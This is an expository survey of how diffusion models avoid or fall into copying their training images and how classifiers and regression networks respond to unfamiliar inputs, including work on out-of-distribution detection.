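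Zeno and colleagues checked this with small networks trained on 30-dimensional points. Of the 435 possible sums of two training points, 429 were stable in a trained network, but only about a quarter of the sums of four were. With the noise level fixed, almost all of 500 runs from random starts ended at sums, and none ended at training points. With a falling noise level, training points became the most common result, because the early high-noise steps draw everything towards the average, and the training points are closer to it than most sums are. Fewer runs ended at training points when the training set was larger. When the networks were trained without weight decay, no runs ended at sums.

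The sums depend on the right-angled corner. If the corner image is missing and the others have equal length, the remaining images form a shape with only acute angles. Three such images form an equilateral triangle, and Zeno and colleagues prove that in this case the process with a fixed noise level first reaches the triangle and then moves to one of its corners, each a training image.

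## Experiments with image generators trained to remove noise

Diffusion models are built to turn noise into images, but a model that fitted its training objective perfectly would be the exact denoiser and could only return training images. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain this as a feedback loop. Each step moves the noisy picture towards the training images closest to it, which increases their weight at the next step, until a single training image has nearly all the weight. Good diffusion models produce pictures that match no training image, so they must depart from the exact denoiser in a way that still yields plausible pictures.

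Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, treat novelty and fidelity as separate qualities, because a model can avoid copying by outputting pure noise and can produce realistic pictures by only copying. They also show that a standard quality measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), cannot detect copying. FID compares the overall statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, and lower values are better. They calculated it against the training pictures and against pictures left out of training. The two values stayed almost equal throughout training, even as the model went from making new pictures to making copies.

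Researchers therefore count copies separately. One common rule is to call a generated picture a copy if its nearest training image is less than a third as far away as the second nearest. This rule misses copies of any picture that appears twice in the training set, because the two nearest images are then equally far away.

### Training on more images

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of U-Net denoisers on celebrity faces from CelebA. The two networks in each pair shared no training images, and their training sets ranged from 1 face to 100,000. The researchers then used both networks to generate images from the same starting noise and compared the results.

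When trained on up to 100 faces, each network returned faces from its own training set. With 1,000, the outputs resembled a training face but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face, and it resembled nothing in either training set. Tests on photographs of bedrooms and with another network design gave similar results.

The agreement between the two networks shows that their outputs no longer depended on which faces each network was trained on. The faces could still be statistically wrong, because two networks of the same design could share the same errors. CelebA also has about 20 pictures of each celebrity, so the two training sets may have contained different photographs of the same people.

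Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, studied what happens between copying training pictures and generating good new ones. They trained U-Nets of four sizes, from 6.7 million to 83 million weights, on between 10 and 100,000 ImageNet photographs. For each combination, they trained four networks on independently drawn sets and estimated how much information a generated picture contains about which network produced it. This amount is large for a copy, because it belongs to one training set, and almost zero for a picture that any of the networks could have made.

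The networks copied their training images when the set was smaller than a critical size, which was larger for bigger networks. Above that size they made new pictures, but these were blurred at first and became realistic only with much more data. The change was spread over more than a tenfold increase in the number of images. Pai and colleagues suggest that networks stop memorising some aspects of the data sooner than others. Their formula for this fits the measurements closely, but it has nine adjustable numbers and they fitted it to only 48 combinations of network and training set.

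### Training for longer

Stopping training early can also prevent copying when the training set is below the critical size. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained U-Nets with 4 million weights on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale faces and tested them at many points during training. The quality of the generated faces levelled off after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image. With 1,024 faces, that is roughly 300,000 steps, so the network makes good faces without copying for about 200,000 steps. By the same figures, a network trained on fewer than about 330 faces would start copying before its faces were good.

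Copying begins later with larger training sets, even when the networks have seen each image equally often. Bonnaire and colleagues used batches of at most 512 images, so a network with a larger set saw each image less often, which could have explained the delay. After 300 steps for each image in the set, a network had seen every image about 150,000 times, however large the set. They therefore ran further experiments in which every step used the whole training set, so that all the networks had seen each image the same number of times at any given step. The delay was still proportional to the size of the set.

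Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to the shape of the exact denoiser. It has a smooth part, which is similar for any large sample of faces, and a jagged part, which depends on the particular images. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first, and the jagged part takes longer to learn as the number of images grows. They derive this behaviour mathematically for a simplified network in which training adjusts only the last layer.

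Marion and Wu found the same proportional delay with 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 photographs. When they varied the size of the network from 3 million to 201 million weights, larger networks began to copy sooner but made better new pictures before that point. The balance between network capacity and amount of data would not by itself predict this, because a larger training set also improves quality but delays copying. Smaller batches and larger learning rates also improved the best pictures made before copying began.

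One of their results has no explanation yet. The quality of the pictures improved, worsened and improved again during training, whether they measured it against training or unseen pictures. They point out that Bonnaire and colleagues' results for faces show the same pattern, but they did not find it in similar experiments on ImageNet.

Marion and Wu argue that training of large diffusion models stops long before copying would begin, and that this now largely settles why the models do not copy their training images. The explanation works best for pictures that appear only once. López Amado and colleagues' network retained photographs that appeared at least 8 times among 50,000, but also some unusual pictures that appeared only once, so an average starting time for copying can hide early copying of individual images. The delay also does not explain what the network has learned by the time training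 stops. Marion and Wu regard this as the main open question.

### New images made from patches of old ones

Kamb and Ganguli answer part of that question for convolutional networks. They worked out the best possible denoiser under two constraints of this design: locality, the limited reach of each output pixel, and equivariance, the identical treatment of every position. In simplified form, the denoiser's output at pixel i is

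D(y)ᵢ = Σₚ wₚ p₀, with wₚ proportional to exp(−‖yᵢ − p‖² / 2σ²)

where yᵢ is the patch of the noisy image around pixel i, p runs over every patch of that size in the training images, and p₀ is the middle pixel of p. This is the exact denoiser applied to patches instead of whole images. Each part of the picture moves towards whichever training patch it resembles most, and distant parts can move towards patches from different images.

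If the training set has only two pictures, one all black and one all white, the exact denoiser can produce only those two pictures. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the patch version can produce any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel has the same colour as most of the 3-by-3 square around it. The number of these patterns grows exponentially with the size of the picture. The best denoiser with equivariance but no locality could produce only shifted copies of the training images, so most of the novelty comes from locality.

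Kamb and Ganguli compared the pictures that their formula and the trained networks produced from the same starting noise. For residual networks, the formula accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in a typical MNIST output, 90 per cent for pictures of clothing and for CIFAR-10, and 96 per cent for faces. For U-Nets the figures were between 89 and 93 per cent, though for faces they had to use a version of the formula in which each patch can come only from the same position in a training image. A U-Net can use information from the whole picture, including where each patch lies relative to the borders, and eyes and mouths appear in similar places in every CelebA portrait.

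The formula depends partly on the networks it predicts, because Kamb and Ganguli measured how large a patch the networks respond to at each noise level and set the formula's patch size to match. The patch starts large and shrinks to less than about five pixels across as the noise is removed. This shrinkage also explains why networks trained on clothing sometimes made the familiar mistake of drawing trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves. Late in the process, parts of the picture more than a few pixels apart develop independently, so nothing controls the total number of legs or sleeves. The formula drew the same faulty garments from the same noise.

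For a U-Net with attention layers, which connect distant parts of the picture, the formula accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in CIFAR-10 outputs. The exact denoiser accounted for 48 per cent, so a fair amount of the agreement can be explained without a theory of patches. Where the formula produced a jumble of patches, the network often seemed to produce a single object against a smooth background, which the theory does not explain.

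Image borders matter here, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. When Kamb and Ganguli removed the borders by joining opposite edges of the image, an MNIST generator made pictures that looked more like textures and less like separate digits.

Locality may come partly from the images themselves. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* that, for a simple statistical model of images, one pixel's influence on the best estimate of another has an upper bound that shrinks with distance. In natural photographs, nearby pixels carry most of the information useful for estimating a pixel, so even a network that can use the whole image could learn to rely on small patches.

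Kadkhodaie and colleagues use the term *geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* in their paper's title to describe another tendency of these networks. Their denoisers break a picture into wave-like patterns that follow its outlines and fill its even areas, then keep the strong patterns and weaken the rest. This method is close to the best possible for pictures made of smooth regions with smooth borders. The networks also tended to use it when trained on simpler collections for which it was not the best method, so the tendency comes from the network and its training as well as from the data.

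*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the theory of patches to generators that work with separate symbols instead of continuous brightness values. For generators that start with all the symbols hidden and gradually fill them in, locality and equivariance are not enough to determine the output, so the theory needs further assumptions about the network and its training.

### Inputs the network never saw in training

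*Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) argues that it matters where a network departs from the exact denoiser. In training, a denoiser is given only training images with noise added. In a space with thousands of dimensions, noise of a given strength moves an image by an almost constant distance. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 values, noise of standard deviation 1 nearly always moves the image by between 53 and 58. The noisy copies of each image therefore lie in a thin shell around it. At most noise levels the shells of different images do not overlap, and the correct output anywhere in a shell is the image at its centre.

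Using a transformer trained on ImageNet, Song and colleagues measured the distance from each unfinished picture to the nearest of these shells, and showed that pictures leave the shells soon after generation begins. After that, the network receives inputs it was not trained on, so its training does not determine its outputs.

They then compared transformers of four sizes with the exact denoiser. Larger networks were closer to it inside the shells and further from it outside them. When they added noise to a training image and used the largest network to remove it, they recovered the original image at all but the highest noise levels. The same network produces new images when it starts from pure noise, so whether it copies depends on the input as well as on its weights.

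In their main experiment, Song and colleagues calculated the exact denoiser for a small set of ImageNet pictures and trained networks to reproduce its outputs. Some networks saw noisy versions of only those pictures. Others also saw noisy versions of many other ImageNet pictures, but the correct outputs were still calculated from the small set. With every network design tested, the first group made new pictures and the second made copies. Being too small or having the wrong design therefore cannot be why the first group did not copy, since networks of the same kind copied when trained on more inputs. Song and colleagues leave open why the networks' outputs outside the shells look like plausible pictures.

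The table compares the four explanations.

| Explanation | Main evidence | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| The network has too little capacity to store the training set | Kadkhodaie and colleagues' networks copied 100 faces but not 100,000, and Pai and colleagues found that larger networks could copy larger sets | Larger networks also make better new pictures |
| Training stops before copying begins | Bonnaire and colleagues saw copying begin after about 300 steps per training image | What the new pictures look like |
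| The design of the network prevents an exact fit | Kamb and Ganguli's patch formula predicts individual outputs | How attention produces whole objects |
| The generator works with inputs it never saw in training | Song and colleagues turned new pictures into copies by widening the range of inputs | Why the untrained answers are plausible |

These explanations are compatible. Bonnaire and colleagues combine the first two: a network copies its training images only when the training set is too small for it and training is long. The network's design also helps determine its output for inputs outside the shells. Song and colleagues found that convolutional networks produced better pictures than transformers that fit equally closely, although transformers reached a close fit with much less computation.

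### The noise levels at which copying begins

Dodson and colleagues tested which steps of the process lead to copies. They trained one diffusion model on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and another on 50,000, then generated pictures with one model but switched to the other for part of the range of noise levels. The table shows the percentage of copies among 256 pictures.

| Noise levels at which the other model took over | Mainly the 1,000-photograph model | Mainly the 50,000-photograph model |
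|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 0 |
| Above 8.4 | 93.0 | 0 |
| 0.14 to 8.4 | 0 | 92.2 |
| Below 0.14 | 91.0 | 0 |

Only the middle range made a difference. With the exact denoiser, by contrast, the last steps alone would produce a copy, because at low noise it returns the training image nearest to its input. Trained networks differ most from the exact denoiser at low noise. Dodson and colleagues gave each denoiser noisy versions of photographs it had not seen and looked at its output after one pass. Below a noise level of 0.3, the exact denoiser for the 1,000 photographs returned a near-copy of a training image almost every time. The trained network hardly ever did so at very low noise. Its copying rate peaked at about 26 per cent, at noise levels between 1.1 and 5.3.

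Their explanation uses the same shells as Song and colleagues'. At low noise the shells are small, so a noisy version of an unseen photograph falls outside all of them, where the network has not learned to replace it with a training image. At high noise the shells cover nearly everything, but the correct answer is a blend of many images. At intermediate noise the shells are wide enough to contain most noisy photographs and the correct answer is still close to a single training image, so training at these levels teaches the network to copy training images.

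This suggests leaving those noise levels out of training. With 2,000 photographs of cars, 78.8 per cent of the pictures from a generator trained in the standard way were copies. Omitting noise levels from 1 to 5 reduced this to 0.7 per cent and improved FID from 3.72 to 2.35. With 1,024 greyscale faces, omitting the corresponding range reduced copies from 75 to 9 per cent, though some ranges involved a trade-off between copying and quality. The generator still passes through the omitted levels when it makes a picture, so there it relies entirely on what it learned at other levels.

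### Leaning towards the training set without copying

A generated image can be new and still depend too heavily on the training set. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, call this structural memorisation. They measured how much better diffusion models restore noisy training images than noisy unseen images. On ImageNet and the CIFAR collections, the gap grew with longer training, larger networks and smaller training sets, and was widest at medium noise levels. After long enough training, the networks got worse at restoring unseen images while still improving on the training images.

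Kaiser and Kollmann reproduce this pattern with points on a circle, alternating between training points and unseen ones. They imitate an imperfect network by blurring the training points with noise of standard deviation δ. The best denoiser for the blurred points is

f(x) = (δ²x + σ²D(x)) / (δ² + σ²)

where σ is the noise level and D is the exact denoiser for a noise level of √(σ² + δ²). The output is therefore a mixture of the input and a weighted average of the training points. At medium noise, D pulls every input towards the nearest training points. This helps when the original was a training point and does harm when it lay between two of them. Greater imprecision or more closely spaced training points make the difference smaller.

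They also examined unfinished pictures during generation. At each stage, they used features from a separate image-recognition network to compare the generator's estimate of the finished picture with its 20 most similar training images and its 20 most similar unseen images. The estimates were closer to the training images, and the difference grew with longer training and larger networks. This difference can arise without any generated picture being a copy. The estimates' similarity to the unseen images did not fall, so the lean towards the training set came with better pictures overall.

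Models that receive extra information about the desired picture depend more on individual training images. Kaiser and Kollmann divided CIFAR-10 into different numbers of classes and gave the network each picture's class. The gap between training and unseen images widened as the number of classes increased, because each class contained fewer pictures.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features*, studied a more extreme case, where each training picture has its own description. They trained U-Nets to turn an 8-by-8 version of a face into a 32-by-32 one. Given the small version of a training face, the network returned that face. Given the small version of an unseen face, it produced a new face that fitted those pixels, but four attempts from different noise gave almost the same result. Many different faces fit the same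 64 pixels, so the attempts should have varied more. With 2-by-2 versions, the outputs varied for both training and unseen faces.

Kim and Lee call the near-identical outputs "malign generalization". In a simplified network, they prove that increasing the width improves the average answer for an unseen description but eventually removes all variation around it. The network then produces one fixed output for each description, close to the average of the pictures that would fit. A user who sees the same face every time could easily mistake this lack of variety for certainty.

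### Blends of different kinds of image

A network that departs from the exact denoiser can also produce kinds of pictures that never occur in the training data. In *Understanding hallucinations in diffusion models through mode interpolation* (2024), Aithal, Maini and colleagues called one form of this "mode interpolation", where a mode is a cluster of similar training examples. They trained diffusion models on points in well-separated clusters and found that some generated points lay in the empty space between neighbouring clusters.

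The exact denoiser's output changes steeply at the border between two clusters. A neural network replaces this steep change with a gentler slope, so inputs on the slope give outputs between the clusters. Because the border region is narrow, most noise still ends up in one of the clusters.

In *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wright (2026) use the same smoothing to explain why diffusion models make good new pictures. They point to a well-known experiment in which researchers add noise to two training images, mix the results and let the network remove the noise. The network produces a plausible picture between the two originals. The exact denoiser would have returned one of the originals, and near the border between them a tiny change in the mixture would have changed which one. Zhou and colleagues propose a training method that deliberately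 increases the smoothing, but warn that too much of it lets distant training images influence the output and makes it less realistic.

Smoothing therefore has good or bad results depending on what lies between the training images. Another possible face usually lies between two similar faces, but the space between two separate clusters may contain nothing that belongs to the data.

Aithal and colleagues also trained a model on simple drawings that contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon. Some generated drawings had two of the same shape. They treat this as another case of mode interpolation, but Kamb and Ganguli's theory suggests a second possible cause. If the model generates distant parts of a drawing independently, two triangles can appear for the same reason that a third trouser leg can. Letting the model use a wider area of the drawing when it generates each part would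 help with this second cause, but not with mode interpolation.

The faulty outputs in these experiments were often detectable because the network's estimate of the finished picture kept changing during the last steps, whereas for normal outputs it settled. Aithal and colleagues discarded outputs whose estimates varied a lot, which removed more than 95 per cent of the faulty ones and kept 96 per cent of the rest. Their method tests whether an output falls outside the range of the training data, so it probably would not detect copies, whose estimates should also settle.

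### Starting from a different kind of picture

A diffusion model can also start from an existing picture with some noise added. If the picture is of a kind the model never saw, the result depends mainly on the amount of noise. Dodson and colleagues prove that at high noise the best denoiser is close to

m(x) = μ + Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹(x − μ)

where μ is the average training image and Σ is a table, the covariance matrix, that records how the training images vary around it. Suppose the noise level is 10. Along a direction in which the training images have a standard deviation of 10, the output keeps half of the input's difference from the average. Where their standard deviation is 1, it keeps about 1 per cent. A model trained on faces would thus keep some of a shoe's overall brightness and broad shading, which also vary between faces, and lose most of what makes it a shoe. The later steps would then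 build a face from what remains.

At low noise, by contrast, Kaiser and Kollmann's formula predicts that the output will stay close to the input. When the noise level σ is a third of the imprecision δ, the input makes up 90 per cent of the output, so a slightly noisy image of a shoe should come back almost unchanged, with most of its noise. The formula describes a simplified denoiser, but it agrees with Dodson and colleagues' finding that trained networks do not replace unseen photographs with training images at low noise.

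SDEdit, an image-editing method that Meng, He and colleagues published in 2021, uses this range. A user paints a rough scene in flat strokes of colour, and the method adds noise to the painting, then removes the noise with a model trained on photographs. The result still looks like a painting if the method adds little noise, but with a lot of noise it looks like a photograph and no longer follows the painting closely. Useful results come from the levels in between, where the layout and colours survive and the model supplies the detail.

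Shocher and colleagues' Idempotent Generative Network has no noise level to set, because it is meant to turn any input into a realistic picture in one pass. "Idempotent" means that a second pass changes nothing, so f(f(z)) = f(z). Training adjusts the first pass to achieve this, but a network that returned every input unchanged would also satisfy it. Training therefore also adjusts the second pass to alter the network's own outputs, which keeps the set of fixed points (inputs the network returns unchanged) small. Ordinary autoencoders are trained without this second adjustment, and Shrivastava's search for a network's fixed points often found images that looked nothing like the training data.

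Shocher and colleagues trained the network on digits and on faces. They then gave the face network noisy faces, greyscale faces and sketches made from photographs, none of which had been included in its training. It returned new, plausible colour faces that kept the general arrangement of the input, with invented colour and detail. Some were blurred. These inputs were all pictures of faces, so the experiment does not show what the network would do with pictures of other things.

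*IT³*, a successor that Durasov, Shocher and colleagues released in 2024, applies the idea to networks that predict labels or numbers. The network can take a proposed answer as an additional input. If feeding the network's own answer back in changes that answer a lot, the method treats this as a sign that the input is unlike the training data. For an unfamiliar input, the method briefly adjusts the weights to reduce this change. The aim is a more accurate answer instead of a picture that resembles the training set.

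## Tests of classifiers and regression networks on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier outputs a probability for each label, and a regression network outputs a number, such as a person's age. Neither can turn noise into an image of a digit, but both can respond to an unfamiliar input with an answer learned in training. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that the outputs of such networks often move towards the optimal constant solution, the single answer that would minimise training error if the network had to ignore its input. Earlier studies had reported nearly the opposite, that networks labelled meaningless images with great confidence.

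### The best constant answer

With N training targets yᵢ and an error measure L, the optimal constant solution is the value of c that minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ L(c, yᵢ)

The best constant output for squared error is the average target. For cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classifiers, it is the share of each label in the training set, so a classifier trained on equal numbers of ten kinds of picture would give each label 10 per cent. Some regression networks predict a mean and a standard deviation, and are trained to make the correct value probable. Their best constant output is the average target and the overall spread of the targets.

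### Measuring the drift

Kang and colleagues trained convolutional networks on seven collections of images and a transformer on a collection of Amazon reviews, using all three error measures. The unfamiliar inputs included corrupted photographs, sketches of familiar objects, blurred faces and reviews by other customers.

The researchers scored how unfamiliar a set of inputs was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training set. A score of 0.5 means the classifier could not separate the two, and 1 means it separated them perfectly. The researchers then measured how far each prediction was from the best constant prediction. Predictions tended to be closer to that constant when the score was higher.

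Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The score stops rising once two sets are easy to separate, even if they differ more. Kang and colleagues also point out that a familiar but unusually uniform set of inputs could score highly. For the Amazon reviews, they kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified, to make the difference larger. Networks are often less certain about inputs they misclassify, so this selection alone would bring the predictions closer to the best constant.

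When a classifier's labels are equally common, the distance from the best constant only measures confidence. The classification results therefore mainly confirm an older finding that classifiers are less confident on unfamiliar inputs. The networks that predict a standard deviation provide better evidence for the wider claim. Their predicted standard deviation rose on rotated digits and noisy photographs, whereas it would have fallen if unfamiliar inputs simply made every output smaller.

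### Why the signal fades

After training, a layer's weights respond strongly to only a few directions, and the values produced by training inputs lie mostly along those directions. Values from unfamiliar inputs lie less along them, so multiplying by the weights gives smaller numbers. This shrinkage builds up over the later layers. If an unfamiliar input kept 80 per cent of its relative strength at each of ten layers, only 11 per cent would remain at the end. Most layers also add constants, called biases, which are the same for every input. As the input's contribution shrinks, the biases come to dominate the output.

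Kang and colleagues checked this on a four-layer MNIST network and a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10. As they rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photographs, both the overlap and the signal in the later layers decreased. When they calculated the output with the signal at a late layer set to zero, the remaining biases alone produced an output close to the best constant prediction. A larger network trained on ImageNet showed the same trends.

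Kang and colleagues prove parts of this account for deep ReLU networks that choose between two labels and have no biases. To fit its training examples, such a network must produce large internal values for them. If the network is deep and wide enough, training also favours weights that respond to almost a single direction in each layer. An input that misses this direction at any layer gets a small output. If a single bias is added at the output, training sets it in proportion to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the examples nearest the decision boundary. The bias is close to the best constant output if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set. Kang and colleagues hypothesise, but do not prove, that unfamiliar inputs miss the favoured direction, since training never adjusts the network to such inputs.

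They also found exceptions, which show that an unfamiliar input can contain something the network responds to strongly. Digits altered to fool a classifier produced stronger signals than the originals in every layer, and the predictions moved away from the best constant. A network trained to estimate age from faces drifted towards the best constant when the faces were blurred, but away from it when impulse noise speckled them with stray pixels. The noise raised the predicted ages, possibly because the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

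### What a drifting autoencoder would produce

Kang and colleagues' account implies a prediction for autoencoders, although they did not test networks that output images. For an autoencoder trained on MNIST, the best constant output is the average of all the digits, a pale blur in the middle of a black square. If the signal from random pixels faded completely, every noise image would come out as this blur after one pass. The attractor account instead predicts that noise ends up at particular training images after enough passes, with different noise leading to different images.

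Both could be true of the same network, because feeding the blur back in might lead to an attractor. To find out, one could measure whether the first output is closer to the average or to its nearest training image, and how much the outputs vary across noise images. The prediction also depends on the biases, because in a network without them a fading signal leaves an output near zero, which is a black image or, if the pixel values are centred, a plain grey one.

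Denoisers are a poor test of this prediction at high noise, because the average is the correct answer there anyway. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026) compares image-restoring networks with a formula that, like Kamb and Ganguli's, blends small patches of the training images. The training images were faces, but the formula also predicted the networks' outputs for other kinds of picture, very closely at high noise. Such a blend depends on the input unless the noise is strong enough to give all patches similar weights. Convolutional networks may therefore fall back on familiar patches in each part of the picture instead of on one average image.

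### Confident answers to meaningless images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) give the best-known evidence that classifiers do not default to caution on unfamiliar inputs. They started from random images and repeatedly altered them, keeping the versions that a classifier labelled most confidently. Within 50 rounds, an MNIST classifier was at least 99.99 per cent confident that images resembling static were digits. Adding such images to the training set under a separate label did not solve the problem, because a new search found others that fooled the retrained classifier.

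The same search worked less well on a classifier trained on ImageNet. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence for images altered pixel by pixel was 21.59 per cent, although the search had found images classified with at least 99 per cent confidence for 45 of the 1,000 labels. A search restricted to regular patterns reached a median of 88.11 per cent in 5,000 rounds. The researchers selected these images for high confidence, so the results show that such inputs exist, but not how a classifier responds to typical noise.

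In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) measured responses to noise that they had not selected in this way. Half of their noise images had random pixels and half had the shuffled pixels of training images, and they smoothed both kinds slightly. The table shows the average percentage confidence in the most likely label.

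| Training data | New images of the same kind | Noise | If all labels were equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1 | 46.3 | 10 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.0 | 72.0 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | 82.5 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1 | 61.4 | 1 |

Confidence was lower on noise than on familiar images, as expected from Kang and colleagues' account, but still far higher than that of the best constant prediction. The CIFAR-10 network was also more confident about noise than about house numbers, classrooms or the photographs in CIFAR-100, so confidence does not fall steadily as inputs become stranger. A confidence threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar CIFAR-10 pictures would also have accepted 82 per cent of the noise.

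Hein and colleagues prove that a ReLU network's confidence can become extreme far from the training data. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its outputs change linearly with the input. Multiplying an image's pixel values by ever larger numbers eventually moves the image into a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the leading label's score and each of the others grows at a constant rate. For example, if there are two labels and the gap between their scores is 0.1 times the multiplier, confidence is 73 per cent at a multiplier of 10 and 99.3 per cent at 50. The proof assumes only that no two labels' scores change in exactly the same way within a region.

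The theorem does not apply directly to images, because brightness has a maximum, but the multipliers need not be large. For random pixels, the median multiplier needed to reach 99.9 per cent confidence was 1.5 on MNIST and 8.1 on CIFAR-10. When Hein and colleagues clipped the multiplied values to the permitted range, each of the four networks was still more than 95 per cent confident about at least 98.7 per cent of the images. Higher contrast strengthens the signal while the biases stay the same, so it can make up for a poor match between the image and the weights.

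### Straight lines beyond the data

Regression networks can extrapolate in straight lines. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained ReLU networks on various curves and tested them outside the training range. The predictions soon became almost perfectly linear along any line leading away from the origin. The researchers proved this for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Such a network can therefore predict accurately far from its training data only if the correct answer is also nearly linear there.

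In the same setting, they prove that a network learns a linear rule everywhere if its training inputs cover every direction. Copying, the task autoencoders are trained on, is a linear rule because each output pixel equals one input pixel. If we apply the proof to each output pixel separately, 1,568 suitable training images, one for each pixel plus the negative of each image, would be enough to make a network copy every 784-pixel image. Digits do not cover every direction, so the proof does not guarantee that a network trained on them will copy every image.

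### What decides between a constant and a straight line

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue that both sets of findings are correct, but for different kinds of network. A classifier's probabilities cannot exceed 1, normalisation layers limit the size of its internal values, and when a high-dimensional input is far from the training data, the output may depend on little more than the biases. A regression network with few inputs, unlimited output and no normalisation has none of these limits, so its output can diverge.

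Their experiments show that when a network's output levels off on unfamiliar inputs, it need not settle at the constant that best fits the training data. They trained small networks to compute x² for inputs between −3 and 3. Beyond this range, a ReLU network continues in a roughly straight line, giving about 27 at an input of 6, where the correct answer is 36. A network with sigmoid units levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, while the best constant for training points spread evenly over the range is 3.

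A limit on the output does not necessarily prevent overconfidence either. A probability cannot exceed 1, but in Hein and colleagues' experiments it came very close. Kang and colleagues found similar trends in networks with and without normalisation, so normalisation is not essential for the drift.

Layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, helps prevent extreme answers. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove that in infinitely wide networks, one such layer keeps the average output over random starting weights within a fixed limit, however far the input is from the training data. Without that layer, some training sets make the output grow indefinitely as the input moves further away. The limit rises with the number of training examples, so it can be far from the average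 target.

Ziomek and colleagues also tested ordinary networks on proteins larger than any in the training set. Networks with layer normalisation explained 50 per cent of the variation in the quantity they were predicting, compared with 31 per cent for those without it. On proteins of familiar size, the two kinds of network performed almost equally well. Ziomek and colleagues stress that a bounded answer may still be wrong.

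Rocha and colleagues consider falling back to a constant more dangerous than divergence in one respect, because users are less likely to question a plausible middling answer than an absurd one. If an age-estimating network returned 900 for a picture of a shoe, the user would notice the fault, but 35 would look normal, particularly to a user who saw only the number.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

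*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) shows that unfamiliar inputs do not always produce smaller internal values than familiar ones, so a detector cannot rely on small values alone. The paper studies 44 ImageNet classifiers using a common detection method, which measures how far an input's internal values are from the average for each label and treats a large distance as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. In many of these networks, the distance was small whenever the values were small, whether or not the input was familiar. The method therefore often misses plain black or single-colour images. Rescaling each input's vector of internal values to the same length before measuring the distance consistently improved detection.

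*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) examined classifiers trained on narrow ranges of images, using eight collections that included tissue samples, satellite pictures and clothing. The pictures in each collection share features that come from the type of camera or microscope. These features could be used to identify a foreign picture, but they do not help to tell the labels apart, so training does little to preserve them. In six of the eight collections, the network's internal values varied in only about as many directions as there were labels. Detectors set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images could miss more than half of the foreign ones, even when these were drastically different.

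Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by also training each classifier to reproduce features from DINOv2, a network trained on many kinds of image. They first removed the information about labels from those features. The share of pictures from other fields that three distance-based detectors missed then fell by 11 to 13 percentage points. Detection using DINOv2's own features missed only about 1 per cent of such pictures, but 81 per cent of pictures from unfamiliar classes in the same field.

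Comparing several networks is another common check, since disagreement may indicate an unfamiliar input. The check fails if the networks all revert to the same constant output and therefore agree. It can also fail when they disagree, because the disagreement can understate their error. In a test by Rocha and colleagues on a two-dimensional curve, the disagreement among six networks was only about 23 per cent of their actual error.

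Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, test how easily a network that classifies table rows can be made to contradict itself. For each new batch of rows, they briefly retrain the output layers to contradict the network's original predictions while still labelling a set of known examples correctly. These two aims conflict less on unfamiliar rows than on familiar ones, so the error on the known examples ends up lower, and the method flags the batch. Across 14 datasets, the method matched or outperformed 15 others at detecting changes in the data that harmed accuracy. The proof that the error will be lower covers only extreme changes, and the condition it relies on did not hold on any of the ten datasets where the researchers checked it.

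*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) also reports that detection depends strongly on the network and advises against basing decisions on such scores alone.

### Choosing a cautious default

Kang and colleagues suggest choosing the training task so that the best constant prediction leads to a safe action. In their example, a system labels CIFAR-10 pictures, earning 1 point for a correct label, losing 4 for a wrong one and getting 0 for abstaining. The network learns to predict the reward for each choice, and the system picks the choice with the highest prediction. Any given label is right for one picture in ten, so the best constant prediction is −3.5 for each label and 0 for abstaining. If the network predicted exactly these constants for unfamiliar pictures, the system would always abstain on them.

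A partial drift towards −3.5 is enough to make the reward-predicting network abstain. If its predicted reward for the correct label starts at 1, the prediction drops below 0 after moving only 22 per cent of the way. An ordinary classifier cannot abstain, so it keeps guessing. In tests on four datasets, the two approaches earned similar rewards on familiar pictures, but the reward-predicting network outperformed the classifier by a growing margin as the pictures became less familiar. Kang and colleagues do not present their approach as the best available method.

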